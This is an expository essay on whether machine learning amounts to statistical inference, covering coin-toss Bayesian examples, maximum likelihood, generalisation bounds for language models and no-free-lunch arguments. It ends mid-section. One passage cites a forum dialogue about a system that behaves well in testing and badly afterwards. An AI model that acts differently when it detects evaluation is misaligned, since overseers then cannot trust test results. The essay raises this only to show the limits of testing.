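# Whether machine learning is statistical inference

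## What statistical inference is, and three ways a learner could perform it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds systems by fitting them to data. A programmer specifies a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes those numbers until the function's outputs agree with a set of examples or earn a high score. Statistical inference is an older discipline that draws conclusions about a population, a process or a future observation from a limited sample. The two fields share much of their mathematics, but it is less clear whether machine learning is a form of statistical inference. This is partly because statisticians disagree about what inference is, and partly because the claim that a machine performs inference can be about its task, its outputs or its inner workings.

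### Ten tosses of a coin

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) defines a statistical method as one that relates data to hypotheses that each assign a probability to every possible data set. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets nine heads and one tail. Each possible value θ of the coin's probability of landing heads is a hypothesis, and the probability it assigns to the observed sequence, θ⁹(1 − θ), is its likelihood.

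Maximum likelihood estimation picks the θ that makes this number largest, here θ = 0.9, the observed fraction of heads. This is the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, which can differ from the most probable hypothesis given the data. After five heads in five tosses, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 1, but hardly anyone would conclude that the coin can never land tails.

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over θ before the tosses. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior, the distribution after the tosses. If the prior is uniform (every θ between 0 and 1 equally plausible), the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood and also peaks at 0.9. Its mean is lower, 10/12 or about 0.83, because θ can fall further below 0.9 than above it. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives the general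 formula for this mean under a uniform prior, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), as if the prior had contributed one extra head and one extra tail. The mean is also the posterior predictive probability of heads on the next toss, which is the average of every θ's forecast, weighted by the posterior.

So far each hypothesis has been a single number. One can also ask whether the coin is fair, which compares a single value (θ = 1/2) with a whole class of hypotheses (θ could be anything). A Bayesian scores a class by its marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior within the class. A fair coin gives any particular sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1024. For a coin of unknown bias with a uniform prior, the probability of a particular sequence with nine heads is the average of θ⁹(1 − θ) between 0 and 1, which is 1/10 − 1/11 = 1/110. The same answer follows without calculus,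 because the uniform prior makes all eleven possible head counts equally probable, and the 1/11 probability of nine heads is split equally among ten sequences.

The data therefore favour "unknown bias" over "fair" by about 9.3 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who began at even odds becomes about 90% confident that the coin is not fair. Someone who began at 100 to 1 in favour of fairness, because the coin came from an ordinary pocket, still favours fairness by about 11 to 1.

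The comparison gets more interesting with less lopsided data.

| Exact sequence | Fair coin | Unknown bias, best-fitting θ | Unknown bias, averaged over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 heads, 1 tail | 1/1024 | about 1/26 | 1/110 |
| 6 heads, 4 tails | 1/1024 | about 1/837 | 1/2310 |

The flexible class includes the fair coin, so its best fit is always at least as good, and anyone who chose between the two by best fit would never prefer the fair coin. But after six heads in ten tosses, the fair coin's marginal likelihood is more than twice that of the flexible class. This is because each hypothesis has a total probability of one to distribute over the 1,024 possible sequences, and a class that assigns more probability to lopsided sequences has less left for balanced ones.

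MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, calls the resulting penalty the Occam factor. The marginal likelihood is roughly the best-fit likelihood times this factor, a number below one equal to the range of parameter values still plausible after the data divided by the range plausible before. MacKay gives the example of the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11, which fits both "add 4 each time" and a certain cubic formula with fractional coefficients. Starting from even odds, he gets about forty million to one for the simple rule, because the cubic family could have produced so many other sequences. The exact figure depends on the ranges allowed for the coefficients, which MacKay accepts because "there is no such thing as inference or prediction without assumptions". The calculation includes no built-in preference for simplicity. The penalty comes from averaging the likelihood over parameter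 values, so a procedure that only looks for the best fit does not automatically include it.

### What frequentists and Bayesians ask

Frequentist (or classical) statisticians do not assign probabilities to hypotheses. A coin's bias, for example, is a fixed value and does not occur with some frequency. Frequentists instead assess a procedure by how far off its results would be, and how often, if it were repeated on new samples. Suppose many people each toss the same coin ten times and use the fraction of heads as their estimate of its bias, θ. On average their estimates equal the true θ (the procedure is unbiased), and with more tosses the estimates converge on it (the procedure is consistent). Similarly, a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. This does not mean that a particular interval contains the true value with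 probability 95%.

Bayesians ask what one should believe, given the prior and the observed data, if one's probabilities are to be consistent with each other. They treat data that might have been observed but were not as irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where this matters. A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and she gets five cups right and the sixth wrong. A researcher who had planned on six cups cannot reject the hypothesis that she is guessing at the usual 5% level, since a guesser would do at least that well with probability 7/64, about 11%. A researcher who had planned to stop at the first mistake, or after six cups at most, can reject it on the same answers, because under that plan only two outcomes are at least as extreme, with a combined probability of 1/32. The likelihoods are identical for both researchers,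 so two Bayesians with the same prior would reach the same conclusion.

Both questions can be asked about the same formula. A frequentist can, for example, evaluate the Bayesian rule (heads + 1)/12 by its average squared error over repeated samples. If the coin is fair, the rule's error is smaller than that of the plain fraction of heads (0.017 against 0.025). If θ is 0.9, the rule's error is slightly larger (0.011 against 0.009).

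Statisticians also disagree about what "inference" means. Jerzy Neyman, a founder of the frequentist school, insisted that his procedures were only rules of behaviour with known error rates, not inferences about whether hypotheses are true. Others in the same tradition, including Ronald Fisher, wanted to interpret the results as evidence. On Neyman's view, a learning system could have excellent guarantees about its error rates without inferring anything.

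### How a neural network gets its parameters

Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks. *Bayesian models and neural networks*, by Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, describes the basic kind as layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant of its own, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them.

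Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small random batch of examples and calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with another batch.

The coin can be modeled by a network with one parameter, w, the logarithm of the odds of heads. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the tosses. If every step uses all ten tosses, each step adds a small multiple of (9 − 10θ) to w. With a multiple of 0.1 and a start at θ = 0.5, the estimate moves to 0.60, then 0.67, and gradually approaches 0.9, where the correction is zero. If each step instead uses one toss chosen at random, heads raise w and tails lower it, and the estimate ends up fluctuating around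 0.9. Both versions perform maximum likelihood estimation in small steps, keeping a single current value of θ and never computing a posterior.

For language models, Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe several stages:

- **Pretraining** adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in very large amounts of text.
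- **Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of instructions and good replies.
- **Training by reward** has no fixed target text. The model produces outputs, human raters or an automatic check score them, and the procedure makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

In-context learning happens after training and changes no weights. The user puts examples of a task into the prompt (the text the model receives), and the model performs the task better. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that language models gave to "heads" as the next word after a prompt listing the results of a series of coin flips.

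Practitioners disagree about where statistics ends and machine learning begins. Gelman (2023), in *Bayesian statistics and machine learning*, says that "machine learning" has no precise definition and can include Bayesian inference as a special case. He associates it with big models, a lot of data and few assumptions, except for the large assumption that the training data resemble the data the system will later be used on, or that the model can capture the difference.

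### Three claims about a learning system

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that produce or approximate that solution, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. For a bird in flight, the three levels would be aerodynamics, the pattern of wingbeats, and the bird's muscles and feathers.

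*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, by Ku, Campbell, the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths and others (2025), applies the scheme to AI. It begins at the computational level, where people, unusually, know the answer because engineers wrote down the training objective. The objective predicts some odd behaviour. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. The number 30 probably appears more often than 29 in ordinary text, and a system built to predict text should do better when the right answer is a probable string.

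Given Marr's levels, "the system performs inference" could mean any of three claims. The problem-level claim is that the system's objective defines an inference problem. The behavioural claim is that its outputs match those of some inference procedure, regardless of how it produces them. The process-level claim, which belongs to Marr's algorithmic level, is that its internal steps carry out such a procedure.

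The problem-level and behavioural claims can both be true of a lookup table while the process-level claim is false. Suppose engineers collect many coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, toss each one eleven times, and train a table with one entry for each possible number of heads in the first ten tosses. Training adjusts each entry to forecast the eleventh toss. This objective poses an inference problem, so the problem-level claim holds. The entry for nine heads settles near 10/12 because that is the fraction of such coins that land heads next, so the behavioural claim holds too. But the process-level claim is false, because the finished table only returns an entry, without representing biases or weighing hypotheses. This matters in practice because the table has no entry to use after twelve tosses, whereas a system that applied Bayes' rule could still forecast the next one.

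Real systems can fail to meet even the behavioural claim. Ku and colleagues report that when researchers asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of logically related events, its answers systematically violated identities that any set of probabilities must satisfy. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) fed coin flips one at a time to seven language models and compared their forecasts with (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). The forecasts usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and larger ones frequently overshot towards 0 or 1. Gupta and colleagues got more favourable results, but they say that they test for Bayesian behaviour and do not claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian. Ku and colleagues point out that a rough match can still be useful, because a system's departures from the ideal are clues to how it works.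 They also concede that neural networks blur Marr's distinction between algorithm and implementation. This complicates process-level claims, which need some agreement on what counts as a step.

A very small network can satisfy the process-level claim. Griffiths and colleagues show that when objects fall into two classes and have yes-or-no features that are independent within each class, a single unit with the right weights outputs exactly the posterior probability of the class. Each weight encodes how strongly one feature favours one class over the other, and the constant encodes the prior odds plus a correction for absent features. Adding the constant to the weights of the features that are present applies Bayes' rule in logarithms. SGD can find these weights without keeping a probability distribution over them, so the network would perform Bayesian inference about each object even though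 its training performed none about the network's parameters.

A claim that machine learning is statistical inference needs to specify the learning process, because showing that it holds for one process does not show that it holds for another. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, analysed the learning process and placed the training algorithm at Marr's algorithmic level. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that researchers can now study the trained model's own representations and algorithms in the same way. When training sets the weights, the hypotheses are parameter settings and the data are the training set. When a model learns from a prompt, the weights stay fixed, the data are the text so far, and the hypotheses concern whatever produced that text. When a system learns from reward, the score is not an observation of the correct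 output, and the scores it receives depend on what it did.

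## Training as frequentist estimation, and what its guarantees say about new data

### Loss functions as likelihoods

The one-parameter network in the coin example performed maximum likelihood estimation because its loss was minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the tosses. Most networks that learn from examples have a loss of this kind. A network that classifies photographs outputs a probability for each possible label (a categorical distribution). Its usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the correct labels of three photographs. If the labels are independent given the photographs, the likelihood is the product, 0.36. The three losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and their sum, 1.02, is minus the logarithm of 0.36. The weights with the lowest total loss are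 therefore the weights with the highest likelihood.

The identity holds for a language model even though neighbouring words depend on each other. Each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole document.

Networks that predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, usually use squared error as their loss. If we treat the output f(x) as the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a fixed variance σ², the density at the observed value y is proportional to exp(−(y − f(x))²/2σ²), so its negative logarithm is (y − f(x))²/2σ² plus a constant. Summing over the examples shows that the weights that minimise the squared error also maximise the likelihood, whatever the value of σ.

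In *No Intelligence Without Statistics*, Fokoué (2025) builds on these equivalences to argue that "All learning is inference", and treats SGD as a computational technique for solving a statistical problem. The equivalences do establish that the problem is statistical in pretraining and in most training on labelled examples, but not whether the weights that training actually returns have the properties statisticians have proved for maximum-likelihood estimates.

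### When no setting of the weights is true

The best-known of those properties, convergence on the truth, assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. Presumably no setting of a language model's weights exactly reproduces the process by which people write, so the relevant case is misspecification, in which none of the hypotheses is true.

As the training set grows, the average loss on it approaches the expected loss under the true distribution p. The expected loss is the entropy of p, which is the loss of a forecaster who knew p exactly, plus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from p to the network's distribution q. The divergence is the average extra loss from forecasting with q when p is true, and it equals the sum over outcomes of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). The weights affect only the divergence, so minimising the expected loss means minimising the divergence. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation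 of Misspecified Models* (1982), the econometrician Halbert White proved that under certain conditions the maximum-likelihood estimate converges on the parameter setting with the smallest divergence. White also showed that the textbook formulas for the estimate's margin of error are generally wrong when no parameter setting makes q match p.

Even the model closest to the truth can be a poor one. Suppose someone tosses coin A, which lands heads 20% of the time, but replaces it on every tenth toss with coin B, which lands heads 80% of the time. A model with a single probability of heads θ and no information about which coin is in use will converge on θ = 0.26. That is wrong for both coins and is the best compromise only for this mixture. If coin B later accounts for nine tosses in ten, a forecast of 0.26 has an average log loss of 1.55 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of one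 half.

Large networks break the conditions behind the classical theory to different degrees. One condition is that the parameters are identifiable, meaning that different settings give different distributions. But reordering the units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output, and even ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders. So the weights have no single best value to converge on. The margin-of-error formulas also fail, because they need the loss to rise in every direction away from a best setting, and in large networks it doesn't. The network's predictions can still converge, and for most purposes only the predictions matter.

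The classical theory also holds the number of parameters fixed while the data grow, but developers of language models often increase both together. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) takes about one parameter for every 20 training tokens as the best use of a given amount of computing. The theory also requires independent data. Tokens in the same document are not independent, though whole documents may be, and the paper notes that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

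Finally, the theory describes the weights that maximise the likelihood, but training may stop well short of them. Language models are typically trained on each piece of text at most once. Image classifiers often reach zero training error, but then many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and the likelihood alone is not enough to distinguish between them.

### Bounds that assume no true model

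Other frequentist results do not require a true hypothesis, identifiable parameters or a perfect optimum. They apply to empirical risk minimisation, which picks the hypothesis with the lowest average loss on the training data. They give guarantees about the generalisation gap, the difference between that training loss and the expected loss on a new case from the same source.

If a classifier is chosen before anyone sees the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its true error rate is likely to exceed its error rate on m independent examples. The probability that this gap is larger than ε is at most exp(−2mε²). With 10,000 examples, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 1.2 percentage points higher than the observed rate.

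Training spoils this argument, since it picks the classifier because it did well on those examples. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one of them gets all ten right, and that person's record is no guide to the eleventh toss. The standard repair is to demand that the guarantee hold for every hypothesis in the class at once, which statisticians call uniform convergence. With N hypotheses, the probability that at least one has a gap above ε is at most N times the probability for a single one. Setting this total equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

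true error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

With a million hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is 2.9 points. Choosing among a million hypotheses instead of testing one raises the bound by only 1.7 points, because it depends on the logarithm of N.

For neural networks, even the logarithm of the number of possible settings is too large to give a useful bound. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. With 50,000 training examples, the bound on the gap between training error and error on new data is about 1,490 percentage points, which is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 100%. Reducing the bound to ten points would take about 1.1 billion examples.

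An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) ruled out much of the hope that a better measure of a class's size would rescue the approach. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones. SGD with unchanged settings fitted the random labels perfectly. When they corrupted only some of the labels, training error was still zero, but error on new photographs rose with the share of corrupted labels, towards the 90% expected from guessing.

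A uniform bound that depends only on the class of networks and the number of examples has to hold for every source of data. The actual gap is 90 points when the labels are random, so the bound for those networks and that many photographs must be at least 90 points. The same bound applies to correctly labelled photographs, even though the networks do well on them. Two standard refinements, which use the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, have the same problem. The VC dimension is the largest number of points for which a class can fit every possible yes-or-no labelling, and Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels. These networks are about as complex as they could be by either measure.

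### Double descent, benign overfitting and soft preferences

The random-label result was one of several findings that seemed to contradict the textbooks. Textbooks traditionally described a trade-off in which small models miss real patterns, large ones fit noise, and error on new data is lowest somewhere in between. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a different curve, called double descent. As the number of parameters grows, test error falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again. A related finding, called benign overfitting, is that a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well.

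Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that double descent is not specific to neural networks and does not need a new theory. Physicists led by Manfred Opper had described it by 1989, and Wilson reproduces it with a linear model. When there are more parameters than data points, infinitely many settings fit the data perfectly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest weights. Adding still more parameters spreads the signal over more of them and allows smoother fits. The review *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) also attributes the second descent to well-chosen inductive biases, and mentions later work by Belkin and colleagues in which the curve can have any number of peaks.

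Wilson's general explanation is a soft preference among solutions. Suppose a very high-order polynomial has a penalty on its coefficients that grows steeply with the order of the term. If the data lie on a straight line, many such polynomials pass through every point, but the straight line has the lowest penalty. If the data are pure noise and no simpler solution fits, the same model is flexible enough to fit the noise. In Wilson's tests, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every data set size, on both simple and complicated targets.

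This idea has an exact counterpart in the bounds. The calculation for N hypotheses gave each one an equal share, δ/N, of the tolerated failure probability, but the shares can differ. If we fix a prior P(h) over hypotheses before seeing the data and give each hypothesis the share δP(h), the total is still at most δ, and ln N in the bound becomes ln(1/P(h)). A hypothesis with high prior probability then gets a tight bound, however many others the class contains.

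A common choice of P gives more weight to hypotheses with short descriptions. If a file of C bits is enough to reconstruct the trained network, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. If the million-weight network compresses to 1,000 bytes, the bound on the gap with 50,000 examples falls from 1,490 points to 24. Reproducing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, since each label carries 3.3 bits and no code can shorten them on average. The bound is then 107 points even without the smaller terms, which is vacuous, as it should be. Wilson cites a 2022 calculation of this type that bounded the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

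Wilson's reply shows that known theory can describe these results, but it does less to predict them, because the bound applies to a network after someone has trained it and found that it compresses well. Wilson also acknowledges that researchers are only beginning to understand how scale and other factors produce the preference for simple solutions. Whether that preference comes from the way functions are distributed over parameter space is a separate question.

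### A Bayesian-looking guarantee for frequentists

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the argument from a single network to a probability distribution Q over networks. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use a sharp version that implies the following simpler one. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m independent examples, every distribution Q satisfies

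true error averaged over Q ≤ training error averaged over Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2m))/δ)) / 2m]

P is a distribution over networks that is fixed before anyone sees the examples, while Q can depend on the examples in any way. Both error terms measure the error when a network is drawn at random from Q for each prediction. KL(Q‖P) measures how far the data have moved Q away from P, and the remaining logarithm loosens the bound slightly so that it fails with probability at most δ. If Q puts all its weight on one network h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which gives nearly the same compression bound as before.

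The literature calls P the prior and Q the posterior, but P need not describe anyone's beliefs, and Q need not come from Bayes' rule. The bound is the kind of result Neyman wanted from statistics. Its probability, 1 − δ, refers to repeated draws of the training set, as with a confidence interval. A badly chosen prior loosens the bound but does not make it false.

When the loss is minus the log-likelihood, the exact Bayesian posterior is the distribution Q that minimizes the total training loss averaged over Q plus the divergence from the prior to Q. The minimum equals minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. For nine heads and one tail with a uniform prior, the average loss is 3.74 and the divergence is 0.96, which add up to 4.70, the logarithm of 110. This sum gives equal weight to fitting the data and staying near the prior. Bounds that weight them differently lead to tempered posteriors.

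The example also shows why a distribution can carry a smaller penalty than a point. The penalty for moving from the uniform prior to the posterior is 0.96, while the penalty for naming one value of θ out of a hundred equally likely ones is ln 100, or 4.6. A learner that does not need a parameter's exact value can avoid the larger penalty.

### Bounds for language models

Until 2023, no generalization bound for a language model guaranteed better performance than random guessing. One obstacle was that cross-entropy has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual next token a probability close to zero. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) mixed a small amount of uniform guessing into the model's predictions, which keeps every token's probability above a fixed minimum. They treated documents as the independent examples. They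 also restricted training to a small set of possible weight changes, so that a short file could encode the result.

For a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), their bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing uniformly among all tokens. Compression made the model much worse. Its loss on validation text was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for a normally trained model, and its output was often ungrammatical. The bound for the normally trained model was 70.76 bits, which is useless because it is higher than the loss from uniform guessing.

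*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) obtained much better bounds by counting tokens instead of documents. Tokens are not independent, but the difference between each token's loss and its expected loss given the preceding text averages to zero whatever that text is, and probability theory has inequalities for such sequences. With up to 1.2 trillion data points instead of millions, the bound remains useful for a much larger model file. Rounding the weights of Meta's published LLaMA2 models to two bits each was therefore enough compression.

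| Source | Model | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues (2023) | GPT-2 small, trained in compressed form | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues (2024) | GPT-2 small, rounded after training | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues (2024) | LLaMA2-7B, two bits per weight | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| Lotfi and colleagues (2024) | LLaMA2-70B, two bits per weight | 6.39 | 14.97 |

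The rows do not all bound the same quantity. The 2023 figure covers new documents, while the 2024 figures keep the contexts from the existing text and cover only new next tokens. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this still requires generalisation, since many different tokens can follow most contexts. They also found that an estimate of the bounded quantity had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes, although they compared only a few models. Simple word-sequence statistics do not explain the result, since the best bound for a model that predicts from the last few tokens by counting was 10.5 bits.

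Finzi and colleagues bounded the same token-level quantity and asked why larger models should generalise. The largest term in their bound is the number of bits in the model per training token, multiplied by the loss of uniform guessing. The number of bits per token stays constant if developers scale parameters and data together. Two smaller terms, the variability of the loss and the increase in loss from rounding the weights, shrink as models grow. With typical values, the bound allows a gap of about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits) above a training loss of around 2 nats. Uniform guessing has a loss of about 11 nats. About 1.2 nats of the gap come from the largest term and about 0.5 from mixing uniform guesses into the model's predictions.

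The actual gap is much smaller than that. When a model is trained on each document only once, every document is new to it, so its loss just before each update is already close to a test on unseen data. The bound rules out a large gap for these models but does not explain why the gap is nearly zero.

Later work measures complexity in other ways. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the active features in a dictionary of the model's internal features. It reports upper bounds on loss of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small and 13.60 for Google's Gemma-2B, compared with 15.62 and 17.97 for guessing. These bounds are better than guessing but far above the models' measured losses of about 7 bits.

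The tightest results so far concern fine-tuning, where the base model can be treated as part of the prior, so that only the bits describing the change to it count toward the bound. Lamb and colleagues studied judges, language models that classify another system's outputs as safe or unsafe. For one model with eight billion parameters, the most compact version of their method stores the entire change in 80 bits, 64 for the weights and 16 for a shared scale. With 10,000 labelled examples, the simple bound given earlier would then allow a gap of about 6 points. Storing a separate scale for each layer takes 576 bits and would allow a gap of more than 14 points. Across five judges and four benchmarks, the tightness of the guarantee depended more on the complexity of the change than on the size of the base model.

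Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did something similar for training by reward, where an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong. They first trained a four-billion-parameter model without limiting its complexity, then trained a second copy to imitate it through a tiny, compressible set of changes. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51% above the base model's accuracy and within 6 to 11% of the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy. Training the first model doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the bound depends only on the final model's description and score, not on how that model was found.

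The prior can include the base model only if the model's developers fixed it without using the examples that the bound relies on. If the pretraining text contained the benchmark's questions, the guarantee does not hold.

### What the guarantees leave out

Someone who only wants to know how often a given model errs can do better with a held-out test set. Hoeffding's inequality then applies directly, without a penalty for model complexity, and gives the margin of 1.2 points mentioned earlier for 10,000 examples. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than such estimates. Lamb and colleagues reply that labelled safety data can be too scarce to set aside, and that a test score gives little insight into which properties of a model make it generalise. The second seems the better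 reason to care about PAC-Bayes bounds, since they connect generalisation to something one can measure and change.

The guarantee may also apply to a different model from the one in use. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) criticizes the LLaMA2 results on this ground, since they hold for the two-bit versions but not necessarily for the originals.

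More seriously, held-out tests and PAC-Bayes bounds both require new cases to come from the same source as the old ones. The forecast of 0.26 for the two coins would pass any test on the original mixture and do worse than guessing on the reversed one. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail if the cases in deployment differ from those in training, unless labelled examples from the new source are available. Because the guarantee covers only the average error, a classifier with a certified error rate of 2% could also be wrong every time on a type of case that makes up 1% of the data.

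A participant in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, raises an extreme version of the problem, in which a system behaves well during testing and badly afterwards. For such a system, being in a test is a feature of the input, so test cases and real cases come from different sources. The participant concludes that trying algorithms and seeing what works is not enough in that case, and that one needs either theory or inspection of the system's internals.

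### No free lunch

All these guarantees depend on a prior or a restricted class, and some assumption of this kind is provably unavoidable. Suppose each object has three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible objects, and a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no labels of six. The other two can be labelled in four ways. Across those four, every possible learner gets one of the two right on average, even one that predicts the opposite of whatever pattern it sees. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 generalises this result. Averaged uniformly over all possible target functions, all learning algorithms have the same expected error on cases outside the training set.

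The theorem is compatible with the compression bound. The bound guarantees good predictions if a simple hypothesis fits the data, which would almost never happen if all labellings were equally likely. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label a thousand objects yes or no, but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ files of at most 100 bits, so fewer than one labelling in 2⁸⁹⁹ has a description that short.

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021), by Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald, argues that many standard learning methods have a general justification relative to a model, which the user supplies along with the data and which expresses the user's assumptions. The paper rejects the sceptical reading of the theorem, on which no learning algorithm has any general justification, because that reading treats an algorithm as a fixed rule that goes from data alone to predictions. Empirical risk minimisation,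 for example, accepts any suitable class of hypotheses and, given enough data, does almost as well as the best member of that class. Bayesian updating accepts any prior. The user still has to judge, from knowledge of the problem, whether the model suits it.

This answer applies to neural networks only if the model, in Sterkenburg and Grünwald's sense, includes the soft preference among the functions a network can represent. For a large network, the class of functions alone is too broad to support a useful guarantee, as the random labels showed. Nobody writes this preference down for a neural network, but someone who computes a compression bound supplies a substitute afterwards, in the form of a file format.

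Wilson also claims that natural data sets tend to have short descriptions and that neural networks share this tendency. That would explain why one architecture now works for text, images and tables, although people had taken the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason to design a specialised learner for each. Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *Machine Learning, Statistical Inference and Induction* (1999) states the older consensus that a learner needs initial hints or restrictions on its hypotheses to get anywhere, and Wilson's polynomial uses a hint without restricting the hypotheses.

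### Does deep learning only borrow the vocabulary?

In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that the mathematics and code of deep learning look like statistical model fitting, but argues that the terms now describe a radically different process. Barak argues that training a modern network is better compared to teaching mathematics to a student than to fitting a curve to noisy observations. By classical statistics, Barak means the version presented in textbooks, and notes that many statisticians have moved beyond it.

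The objection has some historical support. In 1992 Stuart Geman and two colleagues used a statistical idea, the trade-off between missing patterns and fitting noise, to argue that general-purpose networks would fail at hard perceptual problems and that designers would have to build in the important properties by hand. Barak observes that this prediction was completely wrong.

Some of Barak's contrasts are weaker than they look. One is that a statistical fit suffers when the data mix several sources, while networks, like students, benefit from variety. With the two coins, the fit suffers because a model with a single θ has to compromise between them. An ordinary statistical model that can tell the coins apart loses nothing from seeing both, and would gain if they had something in common. Another contrast is that some problems are consistently harder than others for all networks, but Barak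 concedes that a mixture of data sources would produce this in a statistical setting too. A third is that networks gain abilities suddenly with scale, but Barak's main example is a Google language model that came in only three sizes.

Two other contrasts hold up better. Barak, Yamini Bansal and Preetum Nakkiran trained one network on labelled images and another on a task that needed no labels. Joining the early layers of the second network to the late layers of the first reduced performance only slightly. The two loss functions correspond to different estimation problems, yet the networks had learned similar internal representations. So describing a network by the likelihood it maximises leaves out much of what it learns.

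The other contrast is that a statistician who fits a curve wants the curve itself, while developers who train a network to predict text or fill in missing parts of images want representations that will serve for other tasks, through further training or a suitable prompt. The training objective does not measure performance on those tasks, and none of the language-model bounds on next-token loss covers them. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own result and suggest that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more than its loss on natural text. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) found that the versions of LLaMA2 that Meta had fine-tuned for conversation had worse bounds on next-token prediction than the originals, although conversation is what most users want from them.

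Fokoué and Barak can therefore both be right, because they make different claims. Fokoué's claim is about what problem is being solved in training, and for pretraining the identity between loss and likelihood settles it. That identity does not explain why the solutions are so useful, which is the subject of Barak's claim.

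## Must any good learner be Bayesian?

Training by maximum likelihood uses no prior and produces no posterior, but many statisticians and philosophers hold that any rational learner must behave as if it had both. If they are right, a network that learns well behaves like a Bayesian, whatever its designers intended. They rely mainly on four results: Cox's theorem and the Dutch book argument, which are about beliefs; Wald's complete class theorem, which is about decisions; and de Finetti's representation theorem, which is about predictions.

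### Degrees of belief as probabilities

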